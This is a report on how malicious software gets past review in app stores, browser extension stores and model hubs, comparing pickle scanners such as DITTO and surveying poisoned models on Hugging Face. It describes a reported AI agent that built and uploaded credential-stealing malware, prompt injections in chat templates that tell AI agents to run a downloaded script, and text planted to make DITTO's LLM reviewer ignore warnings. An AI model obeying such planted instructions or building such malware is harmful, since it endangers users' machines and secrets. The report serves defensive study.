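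The results also support the point that uniformity makes emulators easier to detect. Checks for features typical of emulators were right 89.9% of the time on average, compared with 79.4% for features typical of real devices. Jing and colleagues attribute the difference to manufacturers' customisation, which leaves few features that all real devices share, whereas emulators are much more alike.

Disguises can also be incomplete. One tool in the study gave apps a made-up device identifier when they requested it the usual way, but apps could still read the original another way. As short-term measures, Jing and colleagues recommend supplying believable false data throughout the emulator and blocking access to details that apps don't need. They also suggest flagging apps that look for signs of an emulator, but this works best for details that harmless apps seldom read. Many harmless apps ask for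 a phone's model or identifier, so flagging every such request would flag them too.

### Harm that arrives after review

Apple was stricter than Google. It reviewed every app before admitting it to the App Store, and iPhones ran only code that Apple had signed. Apple disclosed little about its review process, but it involved people as well as automated tools. Two experiments showed that an app could pass the review by delaying its harmful behavior until afterward.

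Miller ran the first, the year before his work on Bouncer. Apple accepted his app InstaStock, which showed stock prices, in September 2011. The Register's *Apple expels serial hacker for publishing iPhone exploit* (2011) reports that Miller revealed its hidden purpose in November. A flaw in Apple's phone software let the app run unapproved code, which Miller could use to copy photos and contacts from a phone remotely. The reviewers saw a working stock app and could not examine this code because it was not yet in the app.

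Apple expelled Miller from its developer programme within hours of the announcement, citing a rule against hiding an app's features. Dark Reading describes the expulsion as a one-year ban. Apple also fixed the flaw quickly, so other apps could not use the same method.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2013) wanted to show in *Jekyll on iOS* that the problem did not depend on one flaw in Apple's software. They adapted an open-source news reader to include harmless-looking pieces of code and some deliberate weaknesses. After the review, a message from their server could exploit those weaknesses and make the app run the pieces in a new, harmful order. Nothing in the submitted app connected the pieces in that order, so even a reviewer who followed every possible path through its code would not have found the harmful one.

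Apple approved the app after seven days. The researchers downloaded it to their own devices and immediately removed it from the store, and Apple's download figures confirmed that nobody else had installed it. The researchers had also set up their server to send the harmful messages only to their test devices, where the app posted tweets, recorded video and read identifying information without the user's consent. They gave Apple a full account of the method in March 2013.

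The experiment is a version of the third pattern. Miller's app downloaded new code after review, so a properly enforced ban on unsigned code would have stopped it. But the news reader received only data, and Apple had signed all the code it ran. A signature or matching hash confirms that code has not changed since review, but not what the code will do with different input.

Wang and colleagues argued that no general method can find all the weaknesses an attacker might plant, and that trying to clear every app of them would slow down a review process that developers already found slow. They recommended monitoring apps on users' phones, where the harmful behaviour has to take place. Permissions would help less, because an app may need the same access for its advertised purpose. For example, a greeting-card app has a good reason to read the address book, and once it has permission, it is hard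 to stop it from sending the contents elsewhere.

Each experiment involved a single app from highly skilled researchers, so neither shows how often Apple's review fails. By then, criminals were using simpler versions of the idea. Trend Micro reported in July 2012 that two fake apps had got past Bouncer by downloading their harmful parts after installation, and had stayed in Google Play for two weeks.

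### Browser extensions that turned after years

Browser extensions, which are small programs that add features to a browser, usually update themselves, so a publisher can replace the code on every user's machine without asking them to reinstall it. This keeps extensions secure when the publisher is honest, but it also makes changing an extension after approval a very effective way to attack users.

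In late 2025, the security company Koi described a case that it attributed to a group it named ShadyPanda. According to Koi's *4 Million Browsers Infected*, five extensions for Chrome and Microsoft Edge, three of them dating from 2018 or 2019, worked as advertised for years. The best known, Clean Master, had more than 200,000 installations and carried Google's "Featured" and "Verified" labels. In mid-2024, when the five had over 300,000 installations in total, the publisher released a harmful update, which browsers installed automatically.

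After its extensions were approved, ShadyPanda updated them to report every website the user visited. They also contacted a server each hour and ran whatever code it returned, so their behaviour could change again without another update. If someone opened the browser's developer tools, the extensions switched to harmless behaviour.

The original versions contained nothing harmful, so no review of them could have detected the harm. The labels and good reviews were accurate when given, but later helped spread the harmful version. Koi published its report more than a year after the update, and the stores had removed the five extensions by then. Koi warned that copies already in people's browsers could still receive instructions.

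Koi's total of 4.3 million users, which the title gives as 4 million, comes mostly from a separate group of five Edge extensions. One of the same publishers launched these around 2023, and they have about 4 million installations. Koi says they were collecting users' data, but doesn't say they were clean for years first. The Australian Computer Society's *Four million browsers infected with spyware* reports that the publisher of the largest one disputes Koi's findings. The better figure for extensions that turned malicious after a long clean period is 300,000, which counts installations, not people known to have suffered a loss.

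Most of the other coverage repeats Koi's account. Brandefense's *ShadyPanda* (2026) notes that the name comes from a single vendor's report, and Koi sells a product that monitors extensions after installation. But Koi published the extensions' identifiers for others to check, and Knutsson (2025) reports that Google and Microsoft confirmed the removals. The harmful update therefore seems well established, but it is less certain that one group was behind all of Koi's cases.

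Koi also says that the stores examine extensions when publishers submit them but do not monitor them afterwards. That is probably too strong, since by Koi's own account the group's earlier extensions disappeared from the stores within weeks or months, after people reported them. Koi says those removals led the group to try a more patient strategy.

Koi's follow-up report, *DarkSpectre*, describes an extension for customising the browser's new-tab page that waited three days after installation before doing anything harmful. It then acted on only about 10% of page loads, using code that it fetched from a server. A tester who finished on the second day would have seen nothing harmful, however many pages they loaded. After the third day, loading 30 pages would have left only about a 4% chance of missing the harmful behaviour, by the missed-trigger formula given earlier and assuming that each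 page load was independent.

### Why cases do not give a rate

These cases show that all four patterns work against real reviewers, and that both researchers and criminals have used them. They are poor evidence of how often this happens, because a case becomes known only after the concealment fails. Koi found many of its later examples by looking for extensions that used the same web addresses as known malicious ones, so that search would have missed a publisher who used separate addresses for each extension.

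The count can also be too high if it includes suspected extensions along with confirmed ones. Koi lists more than 85 "sleeper" extensions whose code it says is currently clean. It expects them to become harmful because they have links to the same group. Some may, but they remain suspects until they do.

Large installation counts don't solve the problem either. Microsoft removed 119 extensions with 2.6 million users from the Edge store in one operation, according to Brownie2019's forum post *119 Edge extensions promised useful tools, instead downloaded malware*, which discusses a paper by Microsoft's researchers. The extensions provided the ad blockers, translators and other tools they promised, so users had little reason to suspect them. But calculating a rate would also require knowing how many extensions Microsoft examined and what share of the malicious ones its methods could find.

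For a more reliable estimate, researchers would have to take a random sample of all approved software and examine every update and everything the software fetched, in several environments. They would have had to monitor a case like Clean Master for about five years before there was anything to find.

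## Controlled tests of model-file scanners

Unlike the cases from app stores and browsers, a controlled test can give a scanner's error rate, at least on the files tested. Researchers collect model files, decide in advance which are malicious, and count the scanner's mistakes. Several teams have done this for pickle-based models since 2025, and their results differ widely, even for the same scanner.

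### How the choice of files shapes a result

Each file in a controlled test is labeled harmless or malicious. The researchers either check the label themselves or take it from earlier work. They then compare the scanner's verdicts with the labels to calculate how often it flags harmless files and how often it misses malicious ones. Files that get no verdict lower the scanner's coverage.

Confirmed malicious models are scarce, so research teams reuse each other's collections. *PickleBall* (2025) tested a restricted loader on 252 harmless and 84 malicious models, and four later teams have used that collection, sometimes with small changes.

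Many of the dataset's malicious files only demonstrate that code can run, for example by printing a message. In *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) tested a dynamic scanner, RE-MOAT, on 80 of the malicious files. With the original labels, RE-MOAT missed 21 files, or 26.2%. The team then relabelled those 21 as harmless. Of these, 18 print a message or do something similar, and three fail or never run their hidden code. RE-MOAT missed none of the 59 files still labelled malicious.

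Both sets of labels are defensible. A printed message is harmless, but a hub may still want to flag a file that uses a known attack technique to print it. However, the relabelled files are exactly the ones RE-MOAT missed, so its perfect score shows little more than that the team's definition of harm matches what the scanner checks for.

False-positive rates vary even more. Qin and colleagues, Ali and Case (*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, 2026), and Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (*SafePickle*, 2026) all included PickleScan in their tests.

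| Test of PickleScan | Harmless files | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ali and Case | 252 from *PickleBall* | 6.3% |
| Ohayon and colleagues, outside data | 255 from *PickleBall* | 7.5% |
| Qin and colleagues | 959, including 253 from *PickleBall* | 28.7% |
| Ohayon and colleagues, own data | 648 from Hugging Face | 100% |

The files explain only part of this. Qin and colleagues' totals imply that PickleScan flagged roughly 95 of the harmless files from *PickleBall*, whereas Ali and Case counted 16 in almost the same set. PickleScan classifies imports as safe, dangerous or unknown, and the most likely explanation is that one team counted warnings about unknown imports as flags and the other did not. The 100% figure is harder to explain. ModelScan, an open-source scanner from Protect AI, also flagged all 648 files, so either the selection of files was unusual or the team interpreted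 the scanners' output very strictly.

Results for Fickling, a scanner from Trail of Bits, vary just as much. It caught 2 of 84 malicious files from *PickleBall* in Ali and Case's test, and all 80 in Digregorio and colleagues' test. The two teams used different versions and probably different modes. A published error rate is therefore hard to apply elsewhere without knowing the scanner's version, its settings and the rule for deciding which outputs count as detections.

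### Three causes of error

A scanner has to find the pickle instructions in a model file before it can check them. The file may be an archive, a compressed file or one inside the other, and each framework has its own code for unpacking it. Scanner developers usually write a separate version of that code. Differences between the two versions cause a loading mismatch, in which the file loads normally for the user but the scanner reads the wrong part or stops with an error.

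Scanners can fail because they don't read a file the same way the user's software does. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) found in *The Art of Hide and Seek* that all four scanners they tested missed 19 of 22 routes by which common frameworks load pickle. Some vendors have since made fixes. Qin and colleagues later made seven samples based on that work, and PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling could not analyse any of them. These failures reduce coverage but don't count towards the false-negative rate.

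The second cause is that denylists of function names are never complete. Python and its add-on packages contain a vast number of functions, many of which call a dangerous one internally. Ali and Case tried 15 published attacks that differed in the function they used. One denylist scanner caught 7 of them and another caught 11.

Allowlists raise false alarms, and they also depend on each permitted name always referring to the code the list's creators intended. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) reports that one of its three types of attack had a 63% evasion rate across ten scanners, some of which use allowlists. Its test files come from a generator called PickleBench, which is unrelated to Qin and colleagues' fixed collection of the same name.

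Even a complete list would not fix the third cause, which is that scanners classify an operation by its name, regardless of context. Qin and colleagues measured the effect on 706 harmless models from popular Hugging Face repositories. PickleScan flagged 177 (25.1%), and Fickling flagged 99.6% of those it could read. Fickling's default allowlist permits only a few built-in Python items, but ordinary models need functions from machine-learning libraries.

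One general-purpose function, which fetches a named part of an object, caused many of the false alarms. It is useful to attackers, but a popular family of image-recognition models also uses it to reconnect a detection component during loading, and another model uses it to look up fixed settings.

An attacker can also hide an attack by making the meaning of one instruction depend on a change made earlier in the file. Qin and colleagues made two samples that work this way. One scanner analysed both and passed them. Another flagged both, but only because of an unrecognised import, without determining what the files would do. A scanner can therefore analyse a whole file without determining what it does.

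### DITTO's method

Qin and colleagues designed their scanner, DITTO, to address these failures. To avoid a loading mismatch, DITTO lets the real framework open the file and find the pickle instructions, then intervenes just before Python would run them.

DITTO then works through the instructions in an imitation of the pickle interpreter. It carries out routine steps, such as building a list of numbers. When an instruction would import something unfamiliar, call it or alter an existing object, DITTO records the operation without performing it and puts a placeholder where the result would go. If a later instruction uses the placeholder, DITTO records the connection. This produces a trace of what the file would do.

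A full trace averages about 255,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words), which is too long to review easily. DITTO keeps only the suspicious steps and the earlier steps they depend on, which cuts the average length by 88.9%. For one malicious model, this left two of 258 steps, one that imported a function that runs text as code and one that called it with text written by the attacker.

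Finally, an LLM reviewer, by default the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reads the shortened trace and judges whether the operations fit ordinary model loading. The reviewer must describe how the file uses each suspicious item before it gives a verdict, and the user receives this explanation along with the trace.

Shortening the trace improved accuracy as well as lowering cost. When Qin and colleagues gave the LLM the full trace, false alarms rose from 7 to 50, and it could not analyse eight files. Irrelevant steps in the full trace seem to have caused the extra false alarms.

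### DITTO's results and the F1 score

The main test used Qin and colleagues' PickleBench, which has 959 harmless and 92 malicious models. The results are averages of three DITTO runs, because an LLM's answers can vary.

| Scanner | Coverage | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | F1 | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.776 | 0.16 |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 0.382 | 0.21 |
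| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.147 | 0.25 |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% | 0.966 | 4.21 |

F1 combines two quantities: precision, the share of flagged files that are malicious, and recall, the share of malicious files that the scanner flags. In terms of counts,

F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + false alarms + missed)

DITTO caught all 92 malicious files and raised 20 false alarms over three runs, or about 7 per run. With 7 false alarms, its recall was 100%, its precision was 92.9% (92/99), and its F1 score was 0.963 (184/191). Using the more precise average of 6.67 gives an F1 score of 0.965, close to the published 0.966.

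The other scanners' scores depend on coverage, because they leave out malicious files that a scanner could not read. ModelScan's seven misses amount to 8.4% of the malicious files it read, so it must have read 83 and caught 76. With about 37 false alarms, the same formula gives an F1 of 152/196, or 0.776. This calculation leaves out nine malicious files that ModelScan could not read. If they count as misses, it failed to flag 16 of 92, or 17.4%, and its F1 falls to 0.741. PickleScan's false-negative rate of 0% likewise leaves out at least the seven loading-mismatch samples.

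DITTO still scores much higher under either method. But an F1 score also depends on how common malware is in the test, and nearly 9% of these files were malicious. Digregorio and colleagues scanned 77,974 model files on Hugging Face and found 23 malicious ones, or about 0.03%.

With the same error rates on such a collection, DITTO would catch all 23 but raise about 540 false alarms, and its F1 would be 0.08. The F1 of 0.966 is useful for comparing scanners on the same files, but not for predicting what a hub's staff would see.

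Qin and colleagues read all 20 of DITTO's false alarms. In 13, the trace had too little information to show that an unusual step was harmless. In the other seven, the LLM described harmless behaviour but gave the verdict "likely malicious". A second check that compares the explanation with the verdict might catch such contradictions.

### SafePickle

Ohayon and colleagues took a simpler approach in February 2026 with SafePickle, a scanner that ignores the names in a pickle and counts how often each type of instruction occurs. A standard machine-learning classifier then learns which mixtures of instructions are typical of malicious files. This method needs no lists, and classification takes less than a millisecond.

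The team collected 727 files from Hugging Face, 648 harmless and 79 malicious. They report an F1 of 90.01% for SafePickle's best version and between 7.23% (ClamAV) and 62.75% (Fickling) for five existing scanners.

However, the comparison uses two different kinds of F1. SafePickle's published rates match a test on 146 held-out files in which it caught 14 of 16 malicious files and wrongly flagged 4 of 130 harmless ones. The usual F1, which measures detection of malicious files, would be 28/34, or 82.4%. The F1 for harmless files is 97.7%, and the average of the two is 90.01%. The scores for ClamAV and PickleScan match the usual F1. SafePickle still has the highest score at 82.4%, but by a smaller margin, and with only 16 malicious files, one more miss would have lowered its detection rate by about six percentage points.

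The test on outside data is a better guide to future performance. Ohayon and colleagues trained SafePickle on their own files and tested it on files from *PickleBall*. It caught 93.0% of the malicious files but flagged 39.2% of the harmless ones, compared with about 3% on its own data. Its published F1 on the outside files is 81.22%, higher than the *PickleBall* loader's 76.09% but lower than PickleScan's 86.79%. That F1 may be too high, because the published rates work out to about 59% for the 82 malicious and 255 harmless files the team describes. The team may instead have used a different mix of files.

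SafePickle did better on two small sets. It caught all nine files modelled on those of Liu and colleagues, most of which the existing scanners could not process. It also caught all five working pieces of malware in the other set, while PickleScan and ModelScan each caught four. SafePickle may therefore be useful as an extra check on files that other scanners cannot process, but its false alarms on unfamiliar harmless models would make it hard to use alone.

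SafePickle's false-positive rate rose more than tenfold just because the harmless files came from another collection. Nobody in these tests was trying to fool the scanner, and Ohayon and colleagues leave deliberately altered instruction mixtures to future work.

### Running a model to see what it does

In principle, a dynamic scanner avoids all three causes of error because it uses the real loading software, needs no list of function names, and records an operation's effects. An early example, *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024), recorded what 12,973 models did while loading, and researchers then reviewed suspicious events by hand. Ali and Case put false positives at 84% of the models flagged this way, because ordinary model software also opens network connections and starts other programs.

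Newer tools try to separate what the model does from what the surrounding software does. Ali and Case's ModelShield loads a model on an isolated Linux machine, runs it on made-up input, and records its system calls, which are requests to the operating system for actions such as opening a file or contacting a server. It traces each call back to the step that caused it and checks for 195 attack patterns. Most patterns require several connected events, such as reading a password file and then sending a similar amount of data to an outside address.

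RE-MOAT flags any action that a framework does not normally perform while loading or using a model, so it can catch an attack that nobody has described before. Digregorio and colleagues identified the normal actions for each framework by running about 1,600 harmless models. Their list has only 27 different entries.

On the files from *PickleBall*, ModelShield flagged none of the 252 harmless models but caught only 47 of the 84 malicious ones. Ali and Case investigated each of the 37 it missed.

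| Reason for the miss | Files |
|---|---|
| The code ran but did nothing harmful, such as only printing a message | 23 |
| The test machine lacked a software package that the file needed | 5 |
| The attack works only on Windows | 4 |
| The attack was broken, or needed a file that was not there | 4 |
| The file was harmless and had the wrong label | 1 |

ModelShield detected 56% of all 84 files, or 84% of the 56 that remained after excluding those that were mislabelled, broken or harmless in effect. After Ali and Case installed the missing packages, it caught 52 of those 56, or 93%. The other four needed Windows. Ali and Case stress that ModelShield flagged every malicious pattern it observed. That is useful to know when improving the tool, but it doesn't protect a Windows user who downloads one of the four missed files.

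Dynamic scanning did better on attacks disguised to get past static scanners. In Ali and Case's test, the dynamic scanner ModelShield caught all 29 published variants. The best of four static scanners caught 19 of the 25 variants that used pickle. The test suited ModelShield, because the team had made all 25 do something conspicuous, which was to try to read a private key as soon as the code ran.

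A further comparison used 10,000 live models from Hugging Face. The four static scanners together flagged 565, but manual inspection confirmed only 8 as malicious, so 98.6% were false positives. ModelShield caught 5 of the 8. Of the other three, two crashed the loading software before they could act, and one read a sensitive file but did nothing further. These results support Ali and Case's conclusion that a hub should use both kinds of scanner.

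The computing power needed is not a convincing reason to skip dynamic scanning. ModelShield takes a median of 12.3 seconds per model, and one copy can process about 4,856 models a day. At the rate Cisco gives for new uploads to Hugging Face, one model every seven seconds, three copies could keep up. Scanning updates, the existing 2.2 million models and files above ModelShield's 5 GB limit would take more computing power, but still a reasonable amount for a large hub.

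Preparing a suitable test machine is harder. Digregorio and colleagues began RE-MOAT's scan of Hugging Face with 88,789 files but excluded 12% of them because the files needed extra packages. Users who download those models will have the packages installed, so any hidden code will run.

Malicious code that delays its activation can defeat both tools, as Ali and Case acknowledge for theirs. Digregorio and colleagues do not claim that their tool withstands deliberate attempts to evade monitoring, and say they know of no malicious model that makes such attempts. This is only mildly reassuring, because the hubs do not appear to run models when checking them, so uploaders have had little reason to evade monitoring.

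The experience with Google's Bouncer suggests that this would change if hubs adopted dynamic scanning. ModelShield places its monitor in the core of the operating system, where the model's code cannot detect it. But the test machine may still be recognisable, especially if every upload runs in one of the same five software environments, as in Ali and Case's study.

### What a perfect score predicts

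DITTO caught all 92 attacks in the test, which is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 3% if future attacks resemble these and the samples are independent. The samples are not very independent, because the seven loading-mismatch samples carry the same harmless message in different wrappings and many of the 83 malicious files from *PickleBall* are similar demonstrations.

Qin and colleagues also chose the files after studying where other scanners failed. Of the 1,051 models, 715 come from that study: 685 for which Hugging Face had no valid scan result, 21 harmless ones that it had labelled unsafe, and nine attacks that the team made. This selection probably exaggerates the new tool's advantage over the older ones, particularly in coverage, although it is reasonable to test a new tool on their known weaknesses. The 21 mislabelled files matter less, because PickleScan's false-positive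 rate in the first test would still have been about 23% without them.

The choice of LLM reviewer had a larger effect. With GPT-4.1-nano in place of DeepSeek's model, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, although its false alarms fell to three. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it made no mistakes. Most or all of the 24 missed files were demonstrations that print a message, so the LLMs may have differed more in what they classified as malicious than in what they detected the files doing. Either way, a result of "no misses" applies only to the combination of scanner, LLM and labels tested. The perfect result with Gemini also means this benchmark is too easy to show whether a later scanner is better.

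An attacker who adapts can choose files that none of these tests contain. DITTO's code is public and its default LLM is openly available, so an attacker could also practice against it in private. In a preliminary test of an adaptive attack, Qin and colleagues hid an attack among more than 800 harmless steps and added text telling the reviewer to ignore warnings. DITTO caught it. They accept that a more sophisticated attempt might succeed, and one failed attempt is little evidence that an attacker who kept trying would also fail.

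DITTO's coverage is more likely to hold up than its record of no misses, because using the framework's own loader removes a cause of error instead of adding more cases to a list. The coverage still depends on DITTO and the user choosing the same loading function, which DITTO by default infers from the file's extension. The record of no misses also depends on an allowlist used to discard steps and on an LLM's judgement of the rest.

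A stronger test would fix the scanner's version and settings, give outside specialists a set number of attempts to get a working attack past it, and report how many specialists succeeded. The closest tests so far, by Liu and colleagues and by Pradhan and colleagues, used older scanners, which did far worse than on ordinary collections of malware. DITTO is newer than both studies, and its score against such specialists is still unknown.

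## Malicious models found on public hubs

Finding out what attackers upload requires searching the hubs, because researchers choose the files used in controlled tests. Since early 2025, such searches have found models that carried working malware and had no warning on their pages. The warning was usually missing because the harmful part was in a file the hub's scanners could not read properly or in a place they did not assess.

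### Pickle files that the scanner passed

In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs described two malicious models on Hugging Face that the hub had not marked unsafe. Both were in PyTorch's format, which is normally a ZIP archive containing a pickle file, but these used a different type of archive. The scanner PickleScan was not set up for that type, which ReversingLabs thinks is probably why it did not flag the models. The pickle files opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker control the computer remotely.

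This was an unusual loading mismatch because PyTorch's standard loading function could not open the archive either. The models probably endangered few people, since a user would have had to unpack the file some other way before the malware could run, and the models did not imitate a popular release. ReversingLabs thought they looked more like a trial of a new method than a finished attack.

ReversingLabs found a second, more important weakness. Both pickles were broken, with invalid instructions soon after the malicious part. PickleScan was designed on the assumption that a file that fails to load can do no harm, and it checked that a file was valid before searching it for dangerous functions. Python, however, runs each instruction as it reads it and fails only when it reaches the damage. ReversingLabs confirmed this by testing a harmless pickle that wrote a text file, and a damaged copy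 of that pickle. PickleScan flagged the intact version. It reported an error for the damaged copy and missed the dangerous function, although loading the file still ran the code.

ReversingLabs reported the models on 20 January 2025. Hugging Face removed them in less than 24 hours and changed PickleScan to recognise threats in broken files. ReversingLabs says its own commercial scanner had flagged both models. The scanner flags any pickle that can run code, start programs or use the network, and the company accepts that harmless models sometimes do these things too. These two detections therefore don't show how often the scanner raises false alarms.

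A year later, a much cruder upload got through. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a supposed copy of Qwen2, Alibaba's family of language models. The repository had no real weights, only a 10.2 KB pickle that opened a reverse shell. It had been on the hub for three days and downloaded 108 times when its discoverers reported it on 30 March. Each of the hub's scanners had either returned "No issue" or still had the file queued, though scans normally take minutes.

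Rapid7, another security company, has found pickle-based model files on Hugging Face that install remote access trojans, which let an attacker control the computer.

### Harmful code outside the pickle

Better pickle scanning would not have stopped three other campaigns in 2026, because each of them could do its harm through ordinary Python files.

The first imitated Privacy Filter, a tool released by OpenAI. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the fake copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and was among the hub's top trending repositories when HiddenLayer identified it on 7 May. Its download counter passed 200,000 before Hugging Face removed the repository. The repository included a script that, when run on Windows, downloaded and started a program that stole passwords and other private data. That program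 was not in the repository, so a signature scan of the upload could examine only the script, and app stores have the same problem with harm that arrives after review.

According to Claw Times, a small news site, the downloaded program also checked for virtual machines and analysis tools before it acted. Digregorio and colleagues knew of no malicious model that tried to evade monitoring, but this campaign shows that the malware a model delivers may well try. A hub that ran the script in an ordinary virtual machine might have detected the download but not the theft.

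The second campaign began in September 2026. The security company Pluto Security traced 31 malicious repositories to seven Hugging Face accounts, according to an article on a Russian security news site (Antipov, 2026, *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*). The repositories were disguised as small test versions of Qwen2. The attackers targeted people who run models on servers with graphics cards, which are also useful for mining cryptocurrency.

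The attack relied on users who had already agreed to run a repository's Python files, so it needed no software flaw. The malicious code ran before any model loaded, and the most popular repository contained no model at all. That repository's script installed a cryptocurrency miner under the name of a Linux system process, restarted it whenever someone stopped it, and removed rival miners. Some versions also opened a reverse shell.

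Hugging Face used scanners from Protect AI and JFrog. Antipov writes that both searched for known malware and dangerous file formats, and that neither recognised what the Python code would do. The file format gave no sign of danger, because Python files are normal in model repositories. A new script also matches no signature, so only judging the script's behaviour would have helped.

Pluto Security discovered the first wave because the attacker had accidentally left backup files in a test account. After complaints, Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese hub, removed the linked accounts. Within days the attacker uploaded 19 more repositories, and later added a version that could break out of a container (a lightweight way to isolate software on a server) and take over the host machine. When Antipov wrote on 31 October, Hugging Face had blocked the most popular repository, but a copy was still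 available under another account. If the copy's files were identical, searching for the blocked files' hashes would have found it.

The third case became public on 24 November 2026. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) gives JFrog's account of a new Hugging Face user who published a fake Llama model designed to steal passwords and access keys from servers. JFrog has high confidence that an AI agent called ARTEX, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, built, uploaded and tested it. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent.

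JFrog could see this much because, fourteen seconds after the upload, the malicious code ran on the machine that had produced it and published that machine's secrets, including the agent's OpenAI key, database password and task list. The malware sent the stolen data to a Hugging Face repository rather than to the attacker's own server. A company that watches for connections to unfamiliar addresses would probably have let this traffic through, since its model servers contact Hugging Face all day. ThreatRoundup suggests letting such servers download from the hub but not write to it.

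The first model carried its malicious code in three places: custom Python files, two pickles and the chat template. Recent versions of PyTorch block such pickles by default, and Transformers blocks the code in the template, so the Python files were the most dependable way to run the attack. The account then tested nine malformed repositories, apparently to see how one loading step would handle them. Five hours after the first upload, it returned under a new name with a supposed Mistral model that had no weights. This model contained no pickle for a pickle scanner to read, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it.

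Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. Only two were bait, nine were the agent's experiments, and two were for stolen data. But the agent's quick series of trials resembles the method of the attacker in the earlier calculation, who keeps changing an upload until it passes.

The March file, the most popular of the Qwen2 fakes, and the agent's second model all lacked a working language model. A hub could easily check whether a repository holds the weights that its settings describe. The check would have to allow for genuine test models, which can be tiny, and attackers could respond by including real weights. But it would catch the crudest fakes, and running it requires no knowledge of malware.

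### The Malspark scan

For a project called Malspark, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. Of these, 226,310 had GGUF files, with 2.56 petabytes of weights in total, according to Faisal. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) adds that the scan read 572,184 chat templates without running any of them. The scan found five malicious models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads by the following day. These models contained real weights and answered questions normally.

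Two of the five came from an account called Mir2k and made up 1,946 of the downloads. Each file had a remote access trojan for Windows hidden after the weights, in a part of the file that the software that runs GGUF models does not read. The trojan could steal browser passwords, record the keyboard and webcam, and mine cryptocurrency when the computer was idle. It could not start by itself. The chat template, which can add instructions that the user never sees, included an instruction for the model to begin each answer with a command. If the user copied and ran the command, it extracted the trojan from the model file and started it.

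The template was clean for the first few days. Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, followed up on the report by checking what was still online.

| Date in November 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 | Mir2k creates 14 repositories, 12 of them empty and named after models that people expected soon |
| 22 and 24 | Mir2k uploads the two models, with the trojan inside and clean templates |
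| 26 | Mir2k replaces both templates with harmful ones, then revises them about nine hours later; Düzgün runs the scan |
| 27 | Düzgün publishes the findings, with all five models still online |
| 28 | Faisal reports that Hugging Face has disabled all five for breaching its content policy |
| 29 | Cornelißen confirms this, but finds a copy of another of the five on Ollama |

This is a post-approval change. Hugging Face scans every commit, so replacing the templates should have triggered new scans, and the delay does not explain how Mir2k got past them. Antivirus engines and pickle scanners raised no alert on the live files. Pickle scanners don't apply to GGUF files, and the antivirus engines had little to recognise because one copy of the trojan was compressed and the other was followed by filler. Cornelißen also points out that Hugging Face's virus scan has a size limit, which many language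 models exceed. Neither kind of scanner checks whether a template's instructions to the model are deceptive.

Because of the delay, even a reviewer who read the templates on 25 November would have found nothing wrong. Düzgün's scan would also have found nothing if it had checked only templates and run a day earlier. The hidden program was there from the start, however, and was easy to detect in principle. A GGUF file records where its weights end, so a scanner can compare that point with the file's size and report any extra data. Düzgün's free tool, gguf-radar, does this and also checks the template. A program can't be hidden this way in a safetensors file, because the loader rejects files with unexplained extra bytes, but safetensors models come with the same kind of template in a separate file.

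Mir2k's 12 empty repositories suggest a larger plan. When one of the expected models came out, people searching for it might have found an existing repository under its name, ready for a malicious file to be added. Until then, the repositories had no files to scan, so no scanner would have flagged them.

The other account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model on 21 and 22 November and advertised them to people interested in security. When a user's message contained a very common phrase, the chat template inserted a fake system instruction telling any AI agent with command-line access to download and run a script. This would have worked only if the model obeyed and the agent had permission. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

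Hugging Face's action did not affect copies on other sites. Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, has its own public library, and one of timdedid's models was still there on 29 November with 173 downloads. Cornelißen did not download the file but compared its published hash with Düzgün's and found an exact match. A hub that imported hash lists from other hubs could have removed the file automatically. Disabling a repository also does not delete copies that users have already downloaded.

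### What the labels on popular models are worth

These cases all involve malicious uploads, but users more often encounter a popular and probably harmless model with a label that may or may not mean anything. Qin and colleagues surveyed 10,023 popular repositories and found 9,544 pickle files, which show how common each label is.

| Hugging Face's scan result | Pickle files | Share of all 9,544 | Publisher of the most popular file, with monthly downloads |
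|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5,840 | 61.2% | OpenAI, 7.2 million |
| Caution | 2,998 | 31.4% | NVIDIA, 1.5 million |
| Unsafe | 21 | 0.2% | BoltzGen, 0.6 million |
| No valid result | 685 | 7.2% | IBM Granite, 2.6 million |

Among the 8,859 files that did have a result, the shares are 65.9% safe, 33.8% caution and 0.2% unsafe.

Qin and colleagues inspected by hand all 21 files in their sample that the hub had labeled "unsafe", its most serious warning, and found nothing malicious in any of them. Most were versions of YOLO, the image-recognition family that also caused false alarms in the scanner tests. If the 21 cases were independent, this result would still be compatible with up to about 13% of such warnings being true, at the 95% confidence level. The share could be higher than that, because so many of the files come from one family that the cases are not very independent.

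That does not justify ignoring the label, because the sample contains only popular repositories, where an attack is more likely to be noticed. An "unsafe" label on a week-old upload from an unknown account is much more likely to be right. Popularity is only moderately reassuring, though, since the leading Qwen2 fake passed 28,000 downloads in under two months.

The 685 files without a result also proved harmless. ClawHub's policy of treating an unfinished audit as an error is safer than leaving the result blank, as Hugging Face does, but applying it strictly here would have held back 7% of popular pickle files and caught no malware. Running the scanner locally is a better option for users. When Qin and colleagues ran PickleScan on these files, it could read 98.4% of them, so someone who sees no label can usually get one this way. False alarms are likely, because PickleScan flagged 22.8% of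 the files it read.

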